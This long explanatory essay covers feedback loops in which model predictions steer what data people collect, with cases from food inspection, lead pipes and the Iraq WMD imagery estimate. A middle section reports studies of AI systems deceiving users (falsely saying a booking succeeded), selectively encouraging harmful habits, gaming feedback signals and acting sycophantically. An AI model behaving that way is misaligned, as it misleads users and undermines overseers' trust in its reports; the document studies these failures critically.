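# When people guided by an AI model also decide what data is collected next

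## The loop between prediction and data collection

In 2015 the Chicago Department of Public Health began using a machine-learning model to schedule food inspections, putting the establishments most likely to commit critical violations first (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, 2019). According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* page, about three dozen inspectors cover more than 15,000 establishments, and the city used the results of nearly 100,000 earlier inspections to make its forecasts. Inspectors then add what they find on visits prompted by a forecast to the same record.

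In a collection loop, a model's output influences what data people gather next, and that data shapes the model's next output. The model produces an output, such as a score, a ranking or a map, which changes what somebody believes about where a violation, a disease or a weapon is likely to be. Based on that belief, they decide where, on whom or on what to gather data next. This choice is a collection decision, known in intelligence work as tasking. Both the people and the next version of the model then rely on the new data. The danger is self-confirming data, which seems to support a belief because the belief determined what people gathered.

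Chicago's loop looks mild because the inspections are routine and the forecast mainly affects their order. The consequences were harsher in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities adopted a model in 2013 that scored applications for childcare benefits by their risk of inaccuracy and treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials suspended the benefits of parents the model selected and investigated them, without being able to see the details behind a score. The software included a self-learning algorithm that could change how it worked with experience. If it learned from the results of these investigations, its predictions helped determine its later training data. That data would have been very poor, because the authorities had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, which gave them a reason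 to find fraud whether or not there was any.

### What a model learns from

Here, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers that predicts something unknown about a case from known facts, called features. For a restaurant, the features might include the type of business, past inspection results and complaints from the public. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, here whether an inspector found a critical violation. During training, a computer uses the features and labels of many past cases to adjust the numbers until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Retraining means training the model again on data that people gathered while an earlier version was in use.

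People use predictions because they have to decide before they know the label. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest way to act on a prediction, which is to choose a threshold and intervene in every case that scores above it. In a collection loop, the intervention is a visit, test or search that also produces the label.

A label is what somebody wrote down. An inspector who finds no violation may have missed one, and a restaurant that nobody visits gets no label. A model cannot distinguish a district with few violations from one with few inspectors unless the data also include detection effort, which is the amount of searching done, counted in visits, patrols, images, tests or experiments.

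### Two districts with the same violation rate

Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, and a visit to either turns up a violation 10% of the time. The city's records happen to hold 60 past violations from A and 40 from B. An inspector makes 100 visits a year and uses a simple model that ranks the districts by their share of recorded violations.

If the inspector divides the visits in proportion to the records, A gets 60 and B gets 40. At a rate of 10%, the inspector finds 6 violations in A and 4 in B. The new violations split 60 to 40, as the model predicted, and will do so every year after. Anyone who checks the forecast against these violations will conclude that it works.

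If the inspector makes all 100 visits to the leading district, A, the inspector finds 10 violations there and none in the other district, and A's share of the records starts to climb. The table shows the results of both rules over ten years, with an even split of visits for comparison. The true share of violations in A is 50% throughout.

| How the inspector divides 100 visits | Yearly finds, A and B | Records after 1 year | Records after 10 years | A's share after 10 years |
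|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the records | 6 and 4 | 66 and 44 | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| All to the leading district | 10 and 0 | 70 and 40 | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| Evenly | 5 and 5 | 65 and 45 | 110 and 90 | 55% |

Even fair looking repairs the record slowly, because the old entries stay in it.

The obvious fix is to divide finds by visits. This works under the proportional rule, because 6 out of 60 and 4 out of 40 are both 10%, so the apparent difference between the districts disappears. It fails under the rule that sends everyone to A, because B has no finds and no visits, and its rate would be zero divided by zero. Correcting for detection effort therefore requires at least some visits to each district.

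The arithmetic above uses averages, but the results of real visits vary by chance. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the proportional rule as draws from an urn of coloured balls. They proved that when the true rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and the starting records. Training a model only on such finds never reveals that the two districts are alike.

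### Changed records and changed outcomes

In this example, inspections don't change how often restaurants in A break the rules, so the only error is in the city's records. But inspections are usually meant to change behaviour. Suppose frequent visits lead owners in A to clean up, and the violation rate there falls to 5%. Sixty visits to A now find 3 violations, while 40 visits to B find 4. The record for A is accurate, but it is a poor guide to how often restaurants there would break the rules if the inspections stopped.

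Collection and action distort the data differently, since collection changes which outcomes people record and action changes the outcomes themselves. Spreading the visits more evenly would correct a lopsided record but not reveal how many violations A would have had without the inspectors.

The way outcomes are recorded can seriously mislead a model even when the population it predicts stays the same. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a toy case that can be pictured as a bank. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten are of a common type and one in ten of a rare type, and the bank's model has a single adjustable number, which cannot go below zero. Raising that number makes the model score the rare type better and the common type worse. With repayment data on everybody, the best setting is zero. But if the bank starts from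 any setting above zero, it accepts only the rare type and sees all of them repay. Retraining then pushes the number to the top of its permitted range, as far as possible from the best setting, although no applicant has changed. This problem is called selective labels, because an earlier decision determines whether anyone records an outcome. It also arises in heart-attack testing, since a patient whom doctors never test gets no test result.

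Changed outcomes can make a model look more or less accurate than it is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A high predicted risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. A high predicted risk of readmission may lead the hospital to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well, so a useful prediction looks wrong in the data. Self-fulfilling predictions are the more dangerous kind because they hide mistakes in how people made and used them, as *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues at length.

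In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 27 papers on feedback in automated decisions and divided the loops more finely, by which part of the process the decision feeds back into.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up to be judged | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
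| ML model | Which cases enter the training data with a label | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan |
| Individual | The real characteristics of a person or place | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The measurements that the model takes in | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone records it | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

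The inspector who never visits district B is an example of a machine learning (ML) model loop, and the high interest rate is an example of an outcome loop. The cleaner kitchens in district A fit the individual loop better because the visits changed the restaurants themselves. Pagan and colleagues use that heading for a similar case, in which incidents fall where inspectors look and rise where they don't. One application can contain several of these loops at once. The classification goes straight from prediction to decision, with a note that human decision-makers may bring in other information. It has no separate place for human belief, so this second link of the collection loop has to be added.

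A simulation by Pagan and colleagues shows how the loops differ in practice. It modeled an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one more interested in a particular video than the other. In the ML model version, the platform learned a user's interest only after recommending the video. Its errors soon fell to almost nothing for the more interested group. Predictions for the other group stayed poor much longer, and improved only because random noise occasionally lifted a few members over the threshold for a recommendation. In the outcome version, a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20% and the lack of one lowered it by 20%. The retrained model drifted from users' real interest by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and stayed there. Accidental exploration (gathering some data where the model does not recommend looking) eventually filled the gap in the records, but it could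 not correct the altered clicks, which the model was predicting quite well. In the feature version, feedback helped by removing an initial underestimate of one group's interest. The researchers chose the simulation's settings, so the results are evidence that such loops can have these effects, but they don't show how often this happens.

This literature often uses the word performativity for the influence of a prediction on the outcome or the data it is about, but usage varies. Pagan and colleagues use performative prediction as an umbrella term for all five loops, whereas Valdrighi and colleagues reserve it for changes in the population and treat missing labels as a separate problem.

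### How active learning differs

A model can still help decide where people look. In active learning, an algorithm uses the model's predictions to choose the next cases to label, and the new labels are used to reduce the model's uncertainty. An inspector who follows a risk ranking goes where the model predicts a violation, while an active-learning algorithm tends to choose the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong.

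After the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, officials had to replace the lead pipes connecting homes to the mains, but they had no reliable records of which pipes contained lead. In the autumn of 2016, crews dug at 171 homes and found lead in the public section of the pipe at 165 of them, or 96%. City records had indicated lead at about 40% of those homes. Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, who were advising the city, took the finding as a sign that the problem was far larger than officials thought (*ActiveRemediation*, 2018). They also saw that the 96% rate could not represent Flint as a whole. Officials had chosen the homes themselves, without an algorithm, because they presumed those homes had lead, and most were in just three neighbourhoods.

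The researchers separated data collection from pipe replacement. A full excavation cost between $2,500 and $5,000, but a truck that loosens soil with a water jet and sucks it up could expose a pipe for as little as $250. The team had wide discretion over where the trucks went, and it picked some homes as a representative sample and targeted others. For the longer run, they proposed choosing homes for inspection at random, with more weight on those where the model is least certain, while replacement crews would keep visiting the homes with the highest predicted risk. In the larger set of pipes that crews had verified by September 2017, more than a fifth were copper on both the public and the private side. The researchers acknowledge that this set was not a random sample either, but it gives some idea of how much the first digs overstated the share of lead.

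Looking for lead where the model's prediction is highest is a natural way to find it, but a poor way to test the model. Rules for choosing the next scientific experiment face the same trade-off. In simulations in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), picking the candidates with the highest predictions was the slowest way to earn verified trust in a model. Sampling uniformly or by uncertainty was faster.

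### Where nothing soon corrects the error

Flint also had the advantage that digging showed conclusively what a pipe was made of, so a wrong prediction wasted only one excavation. For restaurants, complaints and food poisoning outbreaks provide a similar check, since they can point to a kitchen that no inspector has visited. Such outside signals do not fully solve the problem. In the policing model of Ensign and colleagues, crimes that residents report weaken the loop but do not remove it.

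Corrections from newly collected data help only if someone uses them. *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (2026) examined how water systems across New York State had recorded predictions about their pipes. Half of the systems that used a predictive model had recorded the same prediction for every address, and in seven of those, the system's own crews had contradicted it. The paper also takes the experience in Flint as a sign that such models work poorly, a more negative view than that of Abernethy and colleagues. The error in New York could still be discovered because the pipes could be dug up and the state publishes the basis for each classification.

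An analyst judging an adversary's weapons has much less evidence. The adversary hides its weapons, so a search that finds none may mean that there are none or that the search was in the wrong place. Years may pass before an inspection or a war reveals which is true. Until then, analysts check the assessment mainly against new intelligence, but the assessment helps determine what intelligence the agencies collect.

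*The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023) applies this to software that selects reports for intelligence analysts. Such software can learn from what analysts click on and show them more of the same, which creates a fast loop within the existing files. Because analysts may also direct what is collected, the paper describes a second loop, "slower but perhaps more consequential", in which a skewed selection of reports skews what agencies gather. The paper argues by analogy with commercial recommendation systems and has no field data from an intelligence agency. Its main historical example, the intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion, involved pressure from policymakers and no algorithm.

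Even so, the mechanism is an old concern in intelligence analysis. The paper repeats a warning from Richards Heuer, who wrote on the psychology of the field, about analysts rejecting hypotheses early because they are unproven, even though they haven't been disproved. Analysts then stop looking for evidence that might have supported the hypothesis, and the lack of such evidence in the files seems to justify the rejection.

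## How model outputs change what people look for

Surveillance produces far more data than analysts can read. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in ISR Operations* (Cook, 2021) cites a 2014 estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that analysts had access to as little as 5% of this data. Cook, a colonel in the Royal Canadian Air Force, proposes software that would monitor analysts' searches and preferences, much as Netflix does with its viewers, and recommend intelligence to match. The software could also generate hypotheses about the data and recommend further collection to test them.

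Such software could drive both a fast loop in what analysts read and a slower loop in what agencies collect. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, describes both loops in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*.

### Two loops around an analyst

Software usually estimates a report's relevance to an analyst's question from signs of interest such as clicks and ratings, because it cannot measure relevance directly. Suppose two reports about a foreign shipyard appear at the top of an analyst's list by chance. People tend to click on items near the top, even if items further down are just as relevant. The analyst reads both reports, starts to think the shipyard matters and opens the next report about it. The software counts each click as evidence of relevance and shows more reports about the shipyard. If it also uses one analyst's clicks to rank reports for others, a whole team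 can end up following a topic that first reached the top of one list by chance.

In the slower loop, the same analysts request new intelligence, such as more satellite images of the shipyard, which changes the supply of reports. Once an agency has photographed the shipyard every week for a year, even neutral software will have more to show about it than about a neglected port, so repairing the software would not remove the imbalance. Software that recommends collection directly, as Cook proposes, would shorten this loop. It could also weaken the loop by looking for evidence against its own hypotheses, which Cook's proposal includes.

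Stray has no measurements from intelligence agencies, and the evidence from commercial recommendation systems is mixed. In many simulations, users see an ever narrower range of content, but these simulations typically assume that people come to prefer whatever they have already seen. Stray considers the narrowing robust because simulations with quite different designs reproduce it, but concedes that it is hard to tell how much recommendation systems shift preferences in practice. Studies that paid people to stay off social media for several weeks found both increases and decreases in polarisation.

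Analysts may not correct the selection themselves, even if they could in principle. Few users of recommendation systems adjust the controls, and people whose beliefs have shifted are unlikely to notice that anything needs correcting. Stray proposes instead that people rate the quality of what the software selects.

### How far advice moves judgement

Both loops depend on people changing their minds in response to what a model shows them. Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured this in experiments with 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

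In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad. Because the human answers were inconsistent, leaning towards the more common answer helped the network match them.

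Another 50 people then gave their own answers, saw the network's answers and could switch to them. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. In a version that showed other people's answers instead, participants switched in 11% of disagreements. The label on the answers accounted for much of the difference. Participants switched 32% of the time when the researchers falsely labeled human answers as an AI's, and 17% of the time when they falsely labeled the network's answers as a person's.

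The answers people gave before seeing the network's answer matter more for a collection loop. Participants called 49.9% of the groups more sad before they had any contact with the network, and 61.4% in the last block of trials with it. They could not have been copying, because they had not yet seen its answer for that group. They had picked up the network's bias, which now affected judgements that looked independent.

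A second experiment, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, found a smaller shift. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 percentage points on average pushed people's estimates up by about 2 points. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with this algorithm. Their estimates were about 5 points too high on average, and the error grew as they went on. An accurate algorithm cut people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although by the researchers' measures both had influenced them equally.

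In the third experiment, which comes closest to a choice about whom to look at, participants repeatedly viewed photographs of six people of different races and genders and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterward, they chose white men 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

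People seem to defer even more to a language model that gives reasoning along with its answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people could consult an AI on an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that participants accepted the AI's faulty reasoning 73% of the time and overruled it 20% of the time. Shaw and Nave found that people deferred more if they trusted AI more or had lower fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

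Bonuses and feedback helped people reject faulty advice. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. But people who use a model's guidance to decide what data to collect seldom get such quick and complete feedback.

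Judging faces, dots and puzzles is very different from an inspector's or an analyst's work, and none of these experiments examined how people decide what data to gather. Professionals may ignore or override advice much more often than these volunteers did, because they have training, often have information about a case that the model lacks, and are accountable for the result. Even the volunteers in the face experiment kept their own answer in two-thirds of their disagreements with the network.

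Heavy workloads have the opposite effect. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026), of the US National Intelligence University, warns that analysts under time pressure may accept AI-generated content uncritically. The article offers opinion rather than measurements, but it raises the possibility, which the experiments leave out, that generative AI may shape how an analyst frames a problem before there is any answer to override.

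### The weight on the model's advice

The strength of this link can be written as a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1:

collection = *w* × the model's ranking + (1 − *w*) × the person's own ranking

A weight of 1 means the person follows the model completely, and a weight of 0 means they ignore it. The formula needs each ranking expressed as a share of the search. In the city with two equally unruly districts, the records favour district A by 60 to 40, so the model would send 60 of the year's 100 visits to A. An inspector who thinks the districts are alike would send 50. If *w* is 0.3, A gets 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 50 = 53 visits.

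A low weight seems to protect the record only if the inspector's own view doesn't come from the model or its data. If the inspector formed that view by reading the same city records the model uses, both rankings favour A by 60 to 40, and A gets 60 visits whatever *w* is, even if the inspector overrides the model.

Past exposure to the model can produce the same result more gradually. Suppose exposure has closed a fraction *a* of the gap between the inspector's original view and the model's. The inspector's current view then gives a weight of *a* to the model's view and 1 − *a* to the original. Putting this into the formula gives the model a total weight of *w* + (1 − *w*) × *a*. An inspector who never consults the model again (*w* = 0) still gives it a weight of *a*.

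The table applies this to the same two districts, with the model updating its ranking from the records each year.

| Weight *w* | Inspector's own view | Visits to A in the first year | A's share of the records after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Even split, formed independently | 58 | 58.7% |
| 0.3 | Even split, formed independently | 53 | 56.2% |
| 0.3 | Halfway between an even split and the model | 56.5 | 57.9% |
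| 0.3 | Same as the model | 60 | 60% |

An independent view can be wrong. If the inspector firmly believed that A deserved 70% of the visits, A's share of the records would drift towards 70%, and the model's output would follow.

The face experiment gives rough estimates of both quantities. Participants adopted the network's answer in about a third of disagreements, so *w* was about 0.33. By the last block, their own rate of sad answers had moved about three-quarters of the way from its starting level to the network's, so *a* was about 0.75. Together, these give the network a total weight of about 0.83. In the follow-up with the moving dots, *a* was only about 0.2. These figures compare overall tendencies, not individual answers, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. Still, an organisation that judges a model's influence by how often staff override it could greatly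 underestimate that influence.

### Tests of the incentive to steer

So far, the influence has been a side effect of giving advice, but training could also reward it. For example, a news recommender trained to predict clicks could improve its score by learning what its readers like, but also by making their tastes more predictable or driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning algorithm will change its own input data, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. They point out that an incentive to cause this shift can exist without having any effect. Changing the readers might improve the algorithm's score, but a learning method that optimizes only the current prediction will not respond to that incentive. The incentive stays hidden until a change in the training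 method makes the algorithm respond to it.

One of their tests is a game in which a program either cooperates or defects each round. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating makes the next round worth one point more. The researchers set the program to count only the current round, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its own future conditions, which the researchers meant to rule out.

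With ordinary training, the programs almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed the test, although the reward for each round had not changed. Programs that happened to cooperate had better rounds afterwards, so they ranked higher and the procedure copied them.

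The failure also occurred without selection between programs. Q-learning, a standard method, was run without a population and settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A program that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the round before, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards, and the method credited the current move for rewards that came from the previous one.

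The proposed fix, context swapping, moves learners between separate copies of the game so that each learner's investment benefits a different learner. This brought cooperation down to nearly the ordinary level, though it still reached 20% in some small populations. In a simulated news service, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests more, and context swapping did not prevent this. The simulation was built so that reading about a topic always increased interest in it. It therefore shows how a training method can amplify such an effect, but gives no evidence about real readers.

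The result matters for collection loops because organisations also choose between models. Suppose a health department tries several versions of a forecast and keeps the one whose predictions best match what inspectors later find. The department could end up keeping a version because it directs inspectors to places where they will confirm its predictions, although nobody meant to reward this.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in language models. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from users played by other language models. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and within a few rounds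 of training it was telling them that the booking had gone through. An analyst who cannot see which searches failed would be in much the same position as these users.

In another scenario, some users gave good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habit, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often showed little change.

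The remedies had mixed results. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Mixing in standard safety data helped little, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the total. All the experiments used simulated users whose reactions the researchers had partly designed, so the results show that training on feedback can produce steering but not how often real users would reward it.

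### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has tried something similar on its own chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of it partly to earn "Love" reactions, a heart that users attach to about one message in a thousand. In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, the most strongly trained one received 28% more hearts than the baseline. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.7%, and sometimes kept saying goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so farewells had become an easy way to earn one. The chatbot was gaming the feedback signal in real use, but the trial did not measure whether it changed anyone's beliefs.

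In a more serious case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

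Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. User approval was therefore both a reward in training and a test of the result, and such a test is unlikely to catch a model that has become too good at winning approval. The episode is evidence that the model behaved sycophantically in use. User feedback probably contributed, although OpenAI changed several things at once. The company's account contains no measurement of how users' beliefs changed.

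Conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, provide some evidence on users' beliefs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to examine 1.5 million of these conversations. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The researchers also describe about 50 cases in which users appeared to adopt a conspiracy theory or other false belief that the assistant had endorsed. Many of these users seem to have acted on the belief, for example by sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. Most expressed no regret.

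Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on such ratings would therefore tend to encourage the wrong behaviour, although the study is observational and cannot show that training had this effect here.

Users' approval of a model and its influence on them may also rise together. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers increase people's trust in a model and their dependence on it. If analysts responded similarly, sycophantic answers would raise *w* and receive high ratings, which are used to train the next version.

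## When more looking is mistaken for more activity

People who look harder for something usually find more of it, even when there is no more of it than before. Reports tend to list what people found but not how hard they searched, so readers can mistake a change in how people searched for a change in how much was there.

The number of finds depends on three quantities:

expected finds = true rate × detection effort × chance of detection

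Suppose an agency photographs military depots from space. A tanker truck is in view in one image out of four, and analysts spot it 80% of the time when it is there, so they average 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 sightings per image. With 50 images in a year, they can expect 10 sightings. If they get 120 images the next year, they can expect 24, although nothing on the ground has changed.

A statistical test could make the mistake worse. If sightings occur independently and average 10 a year, a year with 24 or more would happen by chance only about once in 8,000 years. An analyst who assumes that the number of images stayed the same would therefore confidently rule out chance and conclude that truck traffic has more than doubled.

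Counting places instead of sightings creates a different illusion, that tanker traffic has spread across the country. At 0.2 sightings per image, two images of a depot have a 36% chance of showing at least one tanker, and ten images have an 89% chance. Among 20 depots with identical traffic, analysts would expect to see tankers at 7 in a year with two images of each depot and at 18 in a year with ten.

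Dividing the number of finds by effort, as with the restaurant inspections, corrects for the extra images. If the second year had produced 30 sightings, the rate would have been 0.25 per image, a real rise of a quarter rather than a tripling. But the division doesn't correct for changes in the chance of detection or in the timing of the images. If supervisors tell analysts to watch for tankers and the analysts begin to spot every one, sightings rise by a quarter with no extra images. An agency that photographs a depot mainly when it expects a delivery will see more tankers per image than one that photographs it at random times.

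Looking too little, or missing most of what is there, causes the opposite mistake. In November 1990, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, a chapter in a 2005 report to the US president on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction (WMD), found that this discovery strongly influenced the agencies' judgements for years.

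### The tanker trucks

In 2002, the agencies erred in the other direction. Through 2001, they had found no evidence that Iraq had restarted large-scale production of chemical weapons, and in 2002 they still estimated its stockpile at 10 to 100 metric tons. That October, in a joint assessment called a National Intelligence Estimate, they raised the figure to at least 100 tons and possibly 500, with much of it added in the past year, and stated that Iraq was again making mustard and nerve agents.

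According to the WMD Commission, analysts based their judgement about new production mainly on satellite images. From March 2002, they saw trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots, with suspicious signs at about 11 sites. The most important sign was the Samarra-type truck, a distinctive tanker that analysts had regularly associated with chemical weapons shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. They also saw unusual security patterns and, at one or more sites, graded topsoil that suggested somebody was hiding something.

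The analysts inferred from the tankers that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. They took the large number of shipments to mean that Iraqi forces already had these weapons, and concluded from this that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. Even if each of these three inferences had an 80% chance of being right, given that the ones before it were right, the conclusion would have had only about an even chance. The WMD Commission warned that layering inferences this way gives a false impression of certainty unless analysts carry the doubt about each one forward.

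Until 2000, the United States photographed Iraq by satellite mainly to support military operations in the no-fly zones. In 2001 and 2002, following recommendations to pay more attention to Iraqi weapons targets, it more than doubled its imagery of them. The most significant expansion, over Baghdad and suspected weapons sites, began in March 2002, the same month analysts began to see the new truck traffic. Some analysts did not fully understand that collection had changed.

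To interpret the rise, they needed to separate sites that satellites had photographed regularly from sites that were new to them. The invented numbers below split the earlier example of 50 and 120 images this way.

| Depots | Images, first year | Sightings, first year | Images, second year | Sightings, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed regularly in both years | 40 | 8 | 40 | 8 |
| Seldom photographed in the first year | 10 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
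| All depots | 50 | 10 | 120 | 24 |

The regularly photographed depots provide a baseline, and sightings there have not risen. All 14 additional sightings come from the other group.

Al Musayyib Barracks, one of the sites that mattered most to the estimate, had no such baseline. Satellites had not photographed it regularly before March 2002 because nobody had linked it to chemical or biological weapons. Analysts still concluded with confidence that truck activity there had expanded, although, as with the district that no inspector visits, they had no earlier rate to compare with the new one.

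The WMD Commission found that the apparent increase in activity "may have been due, at least in part," to the greater volume of imagery. It was more confident that mistaking more imagery for more activity "likely contributed" to the mistaken estimate. The Commission did not report how many images and sightings there were, so its explanation is plausible, but readers cannot work out how much of the increase would remain after correcting for the extra imagery.

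After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that production had resumed. The group investigated 11 sites linked to the suspected shipments and inspected in depth the two where the pre-war signs had seemed strongest. Neither held chemical munitions. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, then re-examined its images of Al Musayyib, using inspections and interviews with the site's former commanders, and concluded that the images showed ordinary maintenance and logistics.

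The analysts had therefore made two mistakes, one about what the trucks were doing and one about whether there were more of them. A record of the number of images could have corrected only the second, because it would not have shown what a tanker carried. But it would have weakened the case that Iraq had added to its stockpile in the past year, and the analysts had inferred new production from that supposed increase.

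Besides the images, the analysts had reports from human sources, none of which they rated highly reliable. Some analysts were also more confident because of reports that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Almost all of those reports came from a source code-named Curveball, who had made them up. One CIA analyst told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons was based on the confidence about biological ones. An error about biological weapons thus made the case for chemical weapons more convincing, without any new evidence about chemical weapons.

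In this search, a human hypothesis took the place of an AI model. Analysts believed that Iraq probably still had hidden weapons, which the WMD Commission considered a reasonable starting point. Over time, they came to presume it was true, and some took contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. If both finding weapons and finding none count in favour of a belief, no amount of new collection can correct it. The Commission urged analysts to weigh competing hypotheses, such as that the trucks were there to supply water or fight fires during shipments of conventional weapons.

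The case documents one full cycle of a collection loop, in which suspicion of Iraq led to more satellites being aimed at it and the resulting images strengthened the suspicion. It is less clear whether the October estimate led to more imagery, which would have started a second cycle.

### The questions policymakers ask

Policymakers can start such a loop without telling anyone what to conclude. Paul Pillar, who coordinated US intelligence analysis on the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, described how in a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*. He compared the agencies' work to turning over rocks in a field with too many to check. If policymakers keep asking about the same few rocks, the agencies concentrate on those, and the resulting volume of reporting makes whatever lies under them seem a bigger part of the problem than it is.

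Pillar's main example was the supposed relationship between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda, which the Bush administration repeatedly asked the agencies to examine. Even if every report was accurate and properly hedged, the growing number of reports could still have given the impression that the relationship was important. The effort relation applies here too, except that the number of reports rises with the number of questions asked instead of the number of images.

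Pillar's complaint was about which questions the agencies spent their time on, and the official inquiry's findings do not contradict it. The letter that opens the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) states that there was no indication that the agencies had distorted the evidence, and the analysts all denied that political pressure had changed their judgements. But an analyst can judge a file honestly without noticing that somebody else's questions determined what went into it. Pillar argued that asking analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms would uncover only the crudest kind of pressure.

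Pillar's account also has limits. He was responsible for some of the disputed intelligence work and criticized the administration, so he was not a neutral observer. His example also concerns al-Qaeda, not the tanker trucks. The Commission attributed the increase in imagery to recommendations that the target deserved more attention. Those recommendations could have come from people who were simply worried about having too little information, which was a sensible worry after the surprise of 1991.

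### Cancers that depend on scrutiny

Unlike intelligence analysts, medical researchers can sometimes test people regardless of whether they suspect disease, so they can measure how much selective testing distorts the record.

In a January 2018 essay in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, H. Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth and Otis Brawley of the American Cancer Society called some cancers "scrutiny-dependent", meaning that the number of diagnoses depends heavily on how hard doctors look. Cancer World's *Cancer risk factors are in eye of the beholder* reports that they define scrutiny as a combination of how often people are examined, how small an irregularity the examinations can detect and how readily doctors label it cancer. In the effort relation, the frequency of examinations is detection effort, and the other two factors affect the chance of detection.

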